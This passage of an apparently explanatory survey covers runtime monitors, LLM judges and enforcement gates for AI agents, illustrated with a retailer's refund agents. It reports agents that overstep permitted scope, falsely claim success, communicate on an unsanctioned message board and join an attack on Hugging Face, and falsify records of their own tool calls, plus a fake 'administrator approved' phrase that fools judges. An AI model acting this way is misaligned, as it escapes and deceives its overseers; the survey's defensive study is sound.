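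This certainty covers only the rules that somebody has written. Ghafouri's rule checker caught every wrong patient, wrong dose and skipped laboratory check. It caught none of the 60 orders with a wrong medical code and only 30% of those with a wrong unit, whereas the judges caught 95% and 99% respectively. These faults were in structured data, so a checker could have found them if its author had thought to write rules for them. The judges did worst on misreported values, catching 49% against the checker's 70%. Some judges rated a run safe even when their explanations mentioned that a value contradicted the record.

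The two methods therefore work better together. The checker found 71% of all the faults, a majority vote of the judges found 87%, and the combination found 97%. However, Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because they passed the checker, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the checker would add in practice.

Supporters of judges can also point out that the realistic alternative is often a tired human reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and did worse as sessions went on, while the judge stopped 89%. This is strong evidence against relying on people to click "approve" dozens of times a day, although the testers weren't protecting their own work and Anthropic was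 evaluating its own product.

Results for other judges and tasks are less encouraging, and safety models built for chat are a poor choice for judging actions. *AgentDoG* tested models on 500 recorded agent runs, half of them unsafe. Among the chat filters, LlamaGuard3 caught 7% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3-Guard caught 11%. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 caught 98%, and a small model that the researchers had trained on agent runs caught 96%.

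Judges are also poor at detecting false claims of success, such as an email confirming a refund that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 on τ²-Bench, while simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83. A better solution for the retailer would be to allow a refund confirmation only if the trace contains a successful refund.

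Yang and colleagues tested whether the permission judges in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code catch actions that go beyond the permitted scope. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying whose, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. The judges approved 54%, 93% and 80% of such actions, respectively. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic tested obviously dangerous commands, while these were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Codex's judge missed 77 of 84 such actions, and a stronger OpenAI model missed 82.

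In 132 of the 143 cases, the limit that the agent overstepped appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool results. When the researchers added it to the request, the judges' misses on those actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The researchers took the added limits from the benchmark's answers, so real users would probably state them less exactly. The limits named an owner, an environment and a software component. If the system records these for every file, a program can compare them with the limit directly, without a judge.

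## How is the work of several agents checked together?

When several agents share a case, each can follow its own rules while the case still goes wrong. If the customer-service agent hands over the broken kettle and the billing agent never picks up the case, the customer gets nothing, but neither agent has done anything forbidden. Coordination properties therefore refer to events from more than one agent. The retailer might start with four:

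- **Every handover gets an answer.** The billing agent reports a refund or a refusal within ten minutes.
- **Agents never wait on each other in a circle.** The billing agent doesn't wait for a customer record that the customer-service agent will release only once billing has finished.
- **Delegated authority does not grow.** The customer-service agent can't get a refund through the billing agent that nobody has authorised.
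- **Agents communicate only through permitted channels.** The two agents exchange messages about a case through the handover tool and nowhere else.

With its deadline, the handover rule is a safety property like the other three.

### Handovers in one log

Checking is easiest when the agents run in one program and take turns, because all their tool calls then go into the same log. The three-agent system in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* was of this kind, a demonstration from Google's Agent Development Kit. A weather agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two helper agents. Under the rules, a helper that receives control must say hello or goodbye in its next tool call and hand control back in the one after. The weather agent must then look up the weather or hand over again. In the same notation, the retailer could write:

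```
to_billing >> (refund | refuse) + to_service
```

Here `>>` means "if this happens, the next events must match", `|` means "or", and `+` means "followed by".

The researchers ran a two-line script that asks for a greeting and the weather ten times per configuration. No run broke a rule when all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. When the two helpers used Llama 3.2, a model small enough for a laptop, three of the ten runs failed. In the failure the paper describes in detail, the greeting agent said hello but transferred control to itself instead of the weather agent. It told the user that it had no access to current weather. The monitor raised two alarms for this one mistake because the wrong transfer also counted as a new handover without a greeting.

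This test is so small that an agent that failed one run in five would still pass ten in a row about 11% of the time. The script also includes no request for a farewell, so the test did not exercise the farewell rule. The test does show that a monitor can catch a failed handover from tool calls alone, without interpreting any text.

Rules about the very next event can also report violations when nothing is wrong. The retailer's rule would do so if the billing agent checked the order before refunding the kettle, or if the log mixed two cases and an event from the other case came in between. The retailer should apply the rule to each case number separately and allow a few other calls before the refund.

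### Authority along a chain of agents

Allegrini and colleagues describe how an agent without access to a sensitive tool can use an agent that has access as a proxy, by giving it an innocent-sounding task. Suppose the customer-service agent may refund up to 100 euros and the billing agent up to 1,000. A customer who persuades the customer-service agent that they are owed 800 euros can't get the money from it directly, but might get it if that agent hands the request to the billing agent. The billing agent's own log would show a refund within its limit.

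The simplest safeguard attaches the sender's permissions to the task. If agent *A* passes a task to agent *B*, then

allowed(*B*, task) ⊆ allowed(*A*, task),

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Delegated budgets follow the same principle. Taken literally, though, the rule would make a specialist agent pointless, since the retailer has a billing agent partly because it can do things that the customer-service agent can't. The extra authority has to come from elsewhere, such as a manager's approval for that order. The monitor then has to trace each large refund back to an approval, which may be in another agent's log.

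### Why separate logs have no single order

Suppose the two agents run on different servers, keep their own logs and communicate by message. Each log records one agent's events in order. Events in different logs can be ordered only through messages, because a message is always sent before it arrives. Lamport described this partial order in 1978. Sorting both logs by timestamp produces a single list, but the servers' clocks may disagree. Even with perfect clocks, the list doesn't show which information had reached which agent.

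In the following run, the customer-service agent records the manager's decisions about the kettle and forwards them to the billing agent, but the messages are slow.

| Step | Event | Status in the merged log | Latest status to reach the billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The billing agent receives the case | Pending | Pending |
| 2 | The manager approves the refund | Approved | Pending |
| 3 | The billing agent considers the refund | Approved | Pending |
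| 4 | The approval reaches the billing agent | Approved | Approved |
| 5 | The manager withdraws the approval | Withdrawn | Approved |
| 6 | The billing agent considers the refund again | Withdrawn | Approved |

A monitor using the merged log would allow the refund at step 3, although the billing agent had no approval to act on. At step 6 it would report a violation, although the billing agent had received no instruction to stop. An auditor can use the merged log to check whether the manager's wishes were followed, but it is the wrong basis for judging the billing agent's decision. The agent also couldn't use it to check itself, because it doesn't have the other log.

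### Causal Past Logic

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, provides a language for checks that depend only on information an agent could have received. An event is causally visible to an agent if a chain of local steps and delivered messages leads from the event to the agent's current step. The chain may pass through other agents. The logic keeps "since" from ordinary temporal logic and adds two ways to read another agent's state:

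- **@*A*.*x*** is the value of *x* at the latest visible event of agent *A*.
- **@*A*(φ)** is true if the formula φ holds at that event.

If no event of *A* is visible, any condition that depends on *A* in this way is false. Before a refund, the billing agent could check

@*Service*.*order* = *order* ∧ @*Service*((*status* ≠ *withdrawn* ∧ *status* ≠ *pending*) S *status* = *approved*).

The equation requires the customer-service agent's latest visible event to concern the same order. The rest of the formula requires an approval in that agent's history, with no withdrawal or new case since. The customer-service agent sets the status to "pending" whenever it opens a case, so an approval for a toaster can't carry over to the kettle. In the run above, the formula is false at step 3 and true from step 4 onwards, including at step 6.

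The agents can evaluate such formulas without a central log. Each agent keeps a table with an entry for every other agent. An entry records how many of the other agent's events are visible to the table's owner, along with the relevant values and formula results at the latest of those events. Every message includes a copy of the sender's table. The receiver compares the counts and copies only the entries that are newer than its own, so a delayed message can't overwrite more recent information.

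Bollig proved that, with this method, the value an agent computes locally at each event is true exactly when the formula is true of the full execution at that event. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof for the mathematical version of the algorithm, but not for the Python program that implements it. For a workflow in which four agents test and merge code, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. These times exclude sending the added data, which grows with the number of agents. In another test, it grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

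The theorem guarantees that the check matches the formula, but the retailer may need more than the formula provides. At step 6, the check correctly approves a refund that the manager no longer wants. If a withdrawal must always stop the payment, the billing agent has to ask for confirmation just before paying, or both agents have to lock a shared approval record while they use it. Both solutions make agents wait for each other.

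### When agents wait on each other

A deadlock occurs when each agent in a group waits for something that another member of the group holds. For example, the billing agent might lock the order record and wait for the customer record, while the customer-service agent holds the customer record and waits for the order record. A monitor with access to all the locks and requests can detect this by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. If the arrows form a loop, the agents in it are deadlocked.

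*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures how often language models deadlock, using a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. A model plays every philosopher and chooses at each step whether to take a fork, release its forks or wait. The table shows the share of runs that ended in deadlock when the philosophers couldn't communicate.

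| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

The benchmark defines deadlock broadly. A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even though one could still put a fork down. It also counts if the philosophers haven't eaten enough after 30 steps. The deadlock rates therefore include runs in which the agents might have recovered. When Claude's philosophers acted one at a time, they failed mostly by reaching the 30-step limit. In those runs, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, so the philosophers ran out of time.

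Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst. One round of discussion before each move barely helped, and 87% of runs still deadlocked. Three rounds reduced this to 0% but required four to five times as many model calls, and five rounds gave 5%. They also tried adding a rule to the prompt that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. No run deadlocked with this rule, and it didn't require the extra calls.

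With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. The rates fell because in a larger group it is less likely that every philosopher holds exactly one fork at the same moment, so the drop is not a good reason to add agents.

Each condition had only 20 to 30 runs, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The effect of three discussion rounds is still far too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had very different rates under the same protocol, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far when they conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. But the retailer can change its protocol more easily than its model, for instance by requiring both agents to lock the customer record before the order record.

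### Ruling out deadlock before the run

Designers can also look for deadlocks before any agent starts. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a coordination protocol for each of 48 tasks. A model checker then searched every possible order of events, up to a limit on the number of queued messages. When it found a deadlock, the language model received the sequence of steps that led to it and repaired the protocol. About 62% of the protocols passed the first check, and all passed after at most four repairs.

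The researchers put each agent's part of the protocol into its prompt. While the agents ran, a monitor rejected any message or lock request that the protocol didn't list, but it didn't check whether the agents took their steps in the right order. With this monitor, 14.1% of runs using checked protocols deadlocked or got stuck in a loop, compared with 31.1% of runs using unchecked protocols. The comparison included runs with deliberately injected faults. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of monitored runs deadlocked even with a correct protocol, because agents departed from the order in their prompts.

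Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, take the order of steps out of the model's hands. A message sequence chart shows each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between lines. The developer writes one workflow for the whole group, and software called ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. Two features prevent deadlock:

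- **Paired messages.** The developer writes each message once, and ZipperGen generates both the sending and the matching receiving step.
- **One decider per choice.** A single agent decides each branch or repetition, and ZipperGen automatically informs every other agent that takes part in what follows.

Without the second feature, the billing agent might wait for an approval after the customer-service agent had decided that the case didn't need one. Bollig and colleagues proved, again with Lean, that any partial run of the derived programs can be extended to a complete one. The language model fills in the individual steps but can't skip a receiving step or wait for a message that the workflow never sends.

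The proof assumes that loops end and that every model call returns, so an agent whose provider stops responding can still leave the others waiting. It also doesn't show that the workflow is correct. In a small test, GPT-4.1 wrote ten workflows for dividing a calculation among agents. All ten ran without deadlock, but four gave the wrong answer. Nor does the proof guarantee that human review happens before an action. The software preserves an approval step if the workflow places one before the action, but in the paper's introductory example the reviewer's comments go only into the final summary, and the plan can run before the review is finished. A retailer that copied this pattern could pay the refund before the manager had looked at it.

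Fixed workflows suit the retailer's refunds, which follow the same few steps every time. They suit open-ended work less well, because a person or another model has to write the workflow before the agents begin. Monitoring lets agents choose their own steps, but it may detect a deadlock only after it has formed. The two can be combined. For example, Bollig's causal checks run inside ZipperGen workflows and determine which branch an agent takes.

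### Communication outside the permitted channels

The monitor in *TraceFix* enforces a list of permitted channels, but it can reject only messages that pass through it. Agents may communicate by other routes, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026 during cybersecurity evaluations with agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

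OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company also runs agents that are allowed to work together through a collaboration tool, so communication between agents was not in itself a violation. The violation depended on which agents communicated and where, so a rule against it must specify both. The rule must also cover every shared service where one agent can leave something for another to find. These agents used an internal service meant for another purpose, and a monitor limited to the official collaboration tool would have missed their messages.

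OpenAI's monitoring detected agents communicating weeks before the company began stopping their runs. One of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert on July 19.

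It is hard to say from this case how well a better monitor would have worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record, so that a tool call appeared to run one command when it had run another. The cases were all small in scale and looked like tests, but a monitor that read only those transcripts would have checked the wrong commands. The software that records tool calls therefore has to run where the agents can't change it.

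## Which properties can a monitor enforce, and with what guarantees?

A monitor can report many violations that it cannot prevent. To prevent a violation, the monitor must detect it in time to stop the action, using only the information it receives. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for ordinary programs in the early 2000s. Two papers from 2026 adapt it to agents, whose actions are often irreversible and whose rules often need a judge to decide whether they have been broken.

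### Monitors that can only stop a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because of three limits:

- **It judges each run separately.** "A customer's nationality must not influence refunds" compares this run with runs that didn't happen, so the monitor can't enforce it.
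- **It can't rely on the future.** If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop the run even if a later event could put things right, because the run may end before that event.
- **It must act after finitely many events.** Every forbidden run therefore needs a point at which the monitor rejects it.

The last two limits together amount to the definition of a safety property.

A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program can't enforce this because time keeps passing. "Every request gets an answer within 24 hours" has the same problem. A monitor can report a missed deadline, but halting the agent won't produce an answer. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can stop the program before it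 reaches the limit. This technically satisfies the rule, but the request still goes unanswered.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies the edit automaton, a more powerful monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later. The paper requires enforcement to be sound, meaning the actions let through always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning runs that already obey the rule come through unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce most prohibitions by blocking everything.

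Take the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It is a liveness property, but an edit automaton can still enforce it:

1. The program requests a payment. The monitor holds it back but behaves towards the program as if the payment had gone through.
2. The program requests the confirmation. The monitor now releases the payment and the confirmation, in that order.
3. If the program never requests a confirmation, the payment never leaves.

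A monitor that holds back actions until it can safely release them can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so during a satisfying run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it holds. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

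The payment rule is a renewal property only if one confirmation can cover all earlier payments. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and the events arrive as pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4 and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but another payment is always outstanding. The monitor can never release all the events received so far in their original order, so even an edit automaton can't enforce this version.

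A monitor can hold an action back only if the agent doesn't need an outside response to it before continuing. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Similarly, an agent issuing a refund may need a transaction number from the payment provider, which won't supply one until it has received the request. The monitor can't take the 80 euros back once they have been sent, so it must decide whether to allow the payment before it knows whether the confirmation will follow. The confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, but blocking the payment may interrupt a run that would have obeyed the rule. In this situation, the edit automaton loses its extra power and can enforce only safety properties.

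The retailer can avoid the problem by redesigning the tool so that a single call makes the refund and queues the email.

### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops the theory for agents with irreversible actions. A gate can allow, block or replace each proposed action, based on what has already taken effect. Ray uses three policies for an assistant that sends email and transfers money:

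- **Personal data.** Never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list.
- **Daily cap.** Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
- **Revoked access.** After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

The rule on revoked access requires one stored flag. The cap requires a running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock. The rule on personal data depends on what a text means.

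Ray first assumes that the gate receives correct answers to all such questions of meaning. A gate can then enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate has enough memory to recognise when a trace has broken the policy. This memory consists of a fixed set of states, some stored values, and counters, such as one for each recipient.

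One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the policy's current state and blocks exactly those actions that would break the policy.

The proof of the other half is by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that isn't a safety property. Then some endless run is forbidden even though each of its finite beginnings can continue into a permitted run. Suppose the gate receives this forbidden run one action at a time. At each step, some permitted run has the same history and the same next action, and transparency requires the gate to allow that action in the permitted run. The gate has the same information in both runs, so it also allows the action in the forbidden one. It therefore allows the entire forbidden run, which contradicts soundness.

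The gate also needs at least as much memory as it takes to recognise violations. A program that simulates the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace at the gate's first intervention recognises exactly the violations, using no more memory than the gate.

The payment rule forbids any run in which a payment is followed by anything except a confirmation. Making random decisions or replacing one action with another doesn't let the gate enforce any additional policies, though a replacement may save useful work.

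### Can a program check the policy in advance?

The gate performs one small check per action. The retailer may also want to know beforehand whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule that can never block an action probably contains a mistake.

Ray proved that no program can answer this question for every policy if the policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so Ray can turn any program into a policy that is broken exactly when the program halts. A general method for checking policies would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

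The question can be answered if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counters stay separate from everyone else's. Two simplifications then make the search finite. First, under a cap of 500 euros, totals of 501 and 5,000 euros are equivalent, because both exceed the cap and neither can fall. Second, if any recipient can exceed the cap, this can also happen in a run with only that recipient.

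These restrictions still allow spending caps, login requirements and revocation, so the retailer would give up little by accepting them. They would not allow a balance that rises with purchases and falls with refunds. The analysis may also take a long time for a complicated policy, though its memory use stays manageable.

### Misses against false blocks

For the rule on personal data, the gate has to rely on a judge that can be wrong. Suppose the judge gives each email one of three scores, with these invented frequencies:

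| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted emails. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 30%. To miss none, it has to block every email. The gate can achieve rates between these by choosing at random whether to block emails with a given score. For example, if it blocks all emails with high scores and a random half of those with medium scores, it misses 25% of violations and wrongly blocks 17.5% of permitted emails.

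The best achievable combinations form a frontier, the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. Ray derives it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. The best rule blocks scores in order of how common they are among violations relative to permitted emails. It therefore starts with high scores, which are 12 times as common among violations, followed by medium scores, which are 1.2 times as common. Further processing of the same scores cannot beat the frontier, but better information, such as where the text of the email came from, can if the judge uses it well.

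Small miss rates also add up over a run. If an agent attempts 20 violations and the gate independently has a 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

### What calibration can promise

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the judge's threshold from examples. It limits the miss rate without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The operator collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a maximum miss rate of δ, the threshold is the score at position

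⌊(*n* + 1)δ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 violations and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the old scores, and only five of these are below the threshold. The expected miss rate is therefore at most 5%.

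With 15 violations, the formula gives position 0, so the gate has to block everything, which meets the guarantee but makes the agent useless. Longer runs need more data because Ray limits the risk for a run of *H* actions by dividing δ by *H*. A 5% limit over ten actions therefore requires at least 199 examples to avoid blocking everything. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division, but the operator then needs recorded runs that resemble future ones.

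Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and Ray used half of these for calibration. With a 5% limit, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. With a 10% limit, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of permitted instructions. These figures are a poor guide to deployed agents because the judges scored instructions alone rather than tool calls in context, but they do show that the method needs a lot of data.

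Ray's guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a gate that misses more than the limit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stricter guarantee, in which the miss rate stays within the limit for, say, 95% of possible samples.

An average violation rate can also hide where the violations occur. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that text from a web page may properly influence the body of an email but should never set its recipient. In the agent runs they replayed, about 12% of arguments set a target, such as a recipient or an account. If all violations fell on these target-setting arguments, a 1% limit across all arguments would allow violations in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a gate kept overall violations to 2.9% but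 let through every attacked target.

Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each type of argument, but this leaves too few examples of rare types. With *n* examples, the lowest limit they can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). For any one model, they had at most 22 calibration examples of credentials such as passwords, so they couldn't guarantee a limit below 4.3%. They had to calibrate credentials together with other high-risk arguments, which guarantees the limit for the group but not for credentials alone.

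All these guarantees assume that future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker will try to break that assumption. When Ray added a short phrase to each judge's input claiming that an administrator had approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. An operator could calibrate to a lower miss rate to leave room for such attacks, but that requires a proven upper bound on how far any attack can raise the miss rate. Testing particular phrases can't provide that bound.

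### When a block changes the agent's next step

The frontier describes a single decision, in which the gate does not influence what the agent proposes. In practice, the agent often learns that the gate has blocked its call and tries something else.

Ray shows why this matters with two imaginary agents that behave identically without a gate. Each agent's first action may be a violation, and its second never is. The judge's scores don't indicate whether the first action is a violation, so a gate that must prevent every violation has to block it. After the block, one agent finishes harmlessly, while the other may propose a new violation. Because both agents have the same ungated records, analysing those records can't show whether the gate has to keep blocking. At the retailer, one model might respond to a blocked refund to a new card by apologising, while another might issue a gift card instead.

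If the operator has an exact model of how the agent responds to blocks, a program can compute the best gate. Ray did this for an invented two-step example with a 5% limit on the risk of a violation. The best gate with full memory of the run blocked an average of 0.55 permitted actions per run. The best gate that used only the current score and step blocked 0.86, and the best fixed threshold blocked 1.14. Nobody has such a model for a real agent, so the alternative is to run the agent with the gate switched on.

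Ray did that as well, using a small open model from 2024 as the agent in 949 AgentDojo runs per condition. One gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls. Another blocked 12% and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

Ray then repeated 389 of the cases with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and five only when it was on. Ray considers the five proof that blocking can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. This seems too strong, because the same 389 cases without a gate produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the five. The argument with the two imaginary agents doesn't depend on this experiment, though, and is enough to show that scores from ungated runs can mislead.

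### Does the monitor receive enough information?

An exact gate also needs to know what has happened. Ferrando's condition for this, that traces which look the same to the monitor must have the same correct answer, has a short proof. Write *obs*(τ) for what the monitor receives from a trace τ, and *b*(τ) for the correct answer, such as "this refund is allowed". A rule that always gives the correct answer from the monitor's view exists if and only if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

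*obs*(τ) = *obs*(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

Suppose such a rule exists. It gives the same answer for any two traces with the same view, and its answers are always correct, so those traces must have the same correct answer. Conversely, if the condition holds, a rule can assign each view the correct answer for any trace that produces it, because all such traces have the same correct answer.

The proof doesn't give a method for computing the answer, but it gives developers something to check whenever they remove data from a monitor's view. The monitor may not need the raw data. For example, it can enforce an approval rule using a trusted note that a manager approved the order, without receiving the manager's password.

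However, the label given to the temporal monitor has to be correct. In one of Ferrando's scripted tests, a report that contained a secret was labelled as containing none. The temporal monitor let the report through, but a second monitor that read the text blocked it. Over seven scripted runs with six unsafe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together, they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe requests.

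### Four conditions for preventing every violation

Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

1. **Complete coverage.** Every effect has to pass a point where the software can hold it.
2. **One request at a time.** Decisions and effects happen in sequence, so the gate checks each request against what has actually taken effect.
3. **Correct rejections.** The gate rejects every request that would break the rule, and no request can go ahead without its answer.
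4. **Reliable blocking.** If the gate rejects a request or fails, the action doesn't happen.

The rule must be a safety property that permits the agent to do nothing. The proof is by induction on the sequence of completed effects. At the start there are none, which the rule permits. Suppose the sequence so far obeys the rule. If the gate blocks the next request, the sequence stays the same. If the request goes through, conditions 3 and 4 ensure that the longer sequence also obeys the rule.

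Each condition might fail at the retailer. An agent with a web browser could issue a refund on the payment provider's website, where no gate holds it. Two agents that share a refund cap could exceed it by requesting refunds at the same moment. A judge could miss a violation. The monitor could time out, and the software could let the call through to avoid delaying the customer.

### Attempts, effects and unknown outcomes

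Ferrando's proof concerns completed effects, and a blocked attempt isn't one. But an agent may not know whether an attempt had an effect. Suppose the kettle case goes as follows:

| Step | Event | Attempted refunds | Completed refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests a refund before the customer lookup, and the gate blocks it | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The agent looks up the customer | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The agent requests the refund again, and the gate allows it | 2 | 0 |
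| 4 | The connection to the payment provider fails before a reply arrives | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 5 | The agent requests the refund once more | 3 | 0 or 1 |

If the retailer permits one refund per order, a gate that counts attempts will wrongly block the request at step 3. A gate that counts only confirmed refunds will allow the request at step 5, and the customer may get two refunds.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that handles this case. Before an allowed call runs, the software records a reservation, and afterwards it records success, failure or an unknown outcome. While the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and counts towards any limit. The gate would therefore block the request at step 5, and an employee could ask the payment provider what happened.

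### Where the software can hold an action

How the agent connects to its tools and to other agents determines whether Ferrando's first condition holds. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, has adapters for LangGraph, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). The table shows what each adapter can do.

| System | Can hold and block | Can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Starting a workflow; explicit updates to its state; calls to guarded tools | Steps and routes inside the workflow; model calls and their output; checkpoints; retries; completions and errors |
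| MCP | Opening a session; calling a tool; reading a resource | Results; errors; cancellations; the capabilities that the two sides agree on |
| A2A | Looking up an agent; sending a message; requesting, subscribing to or cancelling a task | Status updates; files and other output; responses; failures |

The middle column applies only to requests that go through AgenticRV's wrappers. For MCP and A2A, developers also have to set the adapter to intercept requests rather than just record them. Other software might be able to hold more.

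If the customer-service agent passes the kettle case to the billing agent through A2A, the retailer can block the handover, but the same adapter can't block the refund that the billing agent then makes on its own server. Blocking the refund requires a separate gate on the billing agent's refund tool.

### What "guaranteed" means

Some of the strongest guarantees for agents come from LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues. They wrote policies in Lean and gave a machine-checked proof that the program that decides tool calls agrees with the policy's formal meaning for every possible history. The program also refuses a call when data is missing or malformed. Otherwise, the condition "the approval has not been withdrawn" might count as true because the record has no entry for withdrawals.

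Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench with five Qwen models. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no calls that the policies forbid, compared with at least 33 without it.

The guarantee assumes that the software reports the state of the database correctly and that every consequential call passes through the gate. It covers only the rules in the formalised policies. A language model helped to draft these policies and the researchers corrected them by hand, so the proofs wouldn't reveal a mistranslated rule. When a judge compared the agents' calls with the original written policies, it still flagged 6.5% of runs in which LeanGuard was active and explained its refusals to the agent, compared with 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard. Some flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that the researchers hadn't formalised.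 In some cases the evidence was wrong because the language model standing in for the customer's confirmation screen recorded confirmations incorrectly.

The guarantee does not cover harm in the agent's replies. On a separate attack benchmark, attacks made through the text of a reply succeeded in 30% of guarded customer-service and travel runs and 41% of unguarded ones.

The retailer could guarantee that no card will receive more than 500 euros in refunds in a day, provided that every refund goes through the guarded tool, the tool's records are correct, and the gate handles one request at a time. The cap would not prevent the agent from refunding 80 euros to a customer whose kettle works, or from refusing a refund to one whose kettle is broken.

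## Can a monitor predict a violation before it happens?

Blocking a call just before it runs helps only if the harm hasn't already been done. Suppose the customer-service agent tells a customer that an 80-euro refund is on its way before handing the case to the billing agent. If the return period has expired, the gate on the refund tool blocks the payment, but the customer already has a written promise that the retailer won't honour. Blocking also can't make the agent meet a deadline.

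A predictive monitor estimates from the trace so far how likely a violation is. Unlike an ordinary monitor, it can raise an alarm before the verdict is certain, so someone can act earlier. Because the verdict is still undecided at that point, some alarms will interrupt runs that would have ended well.

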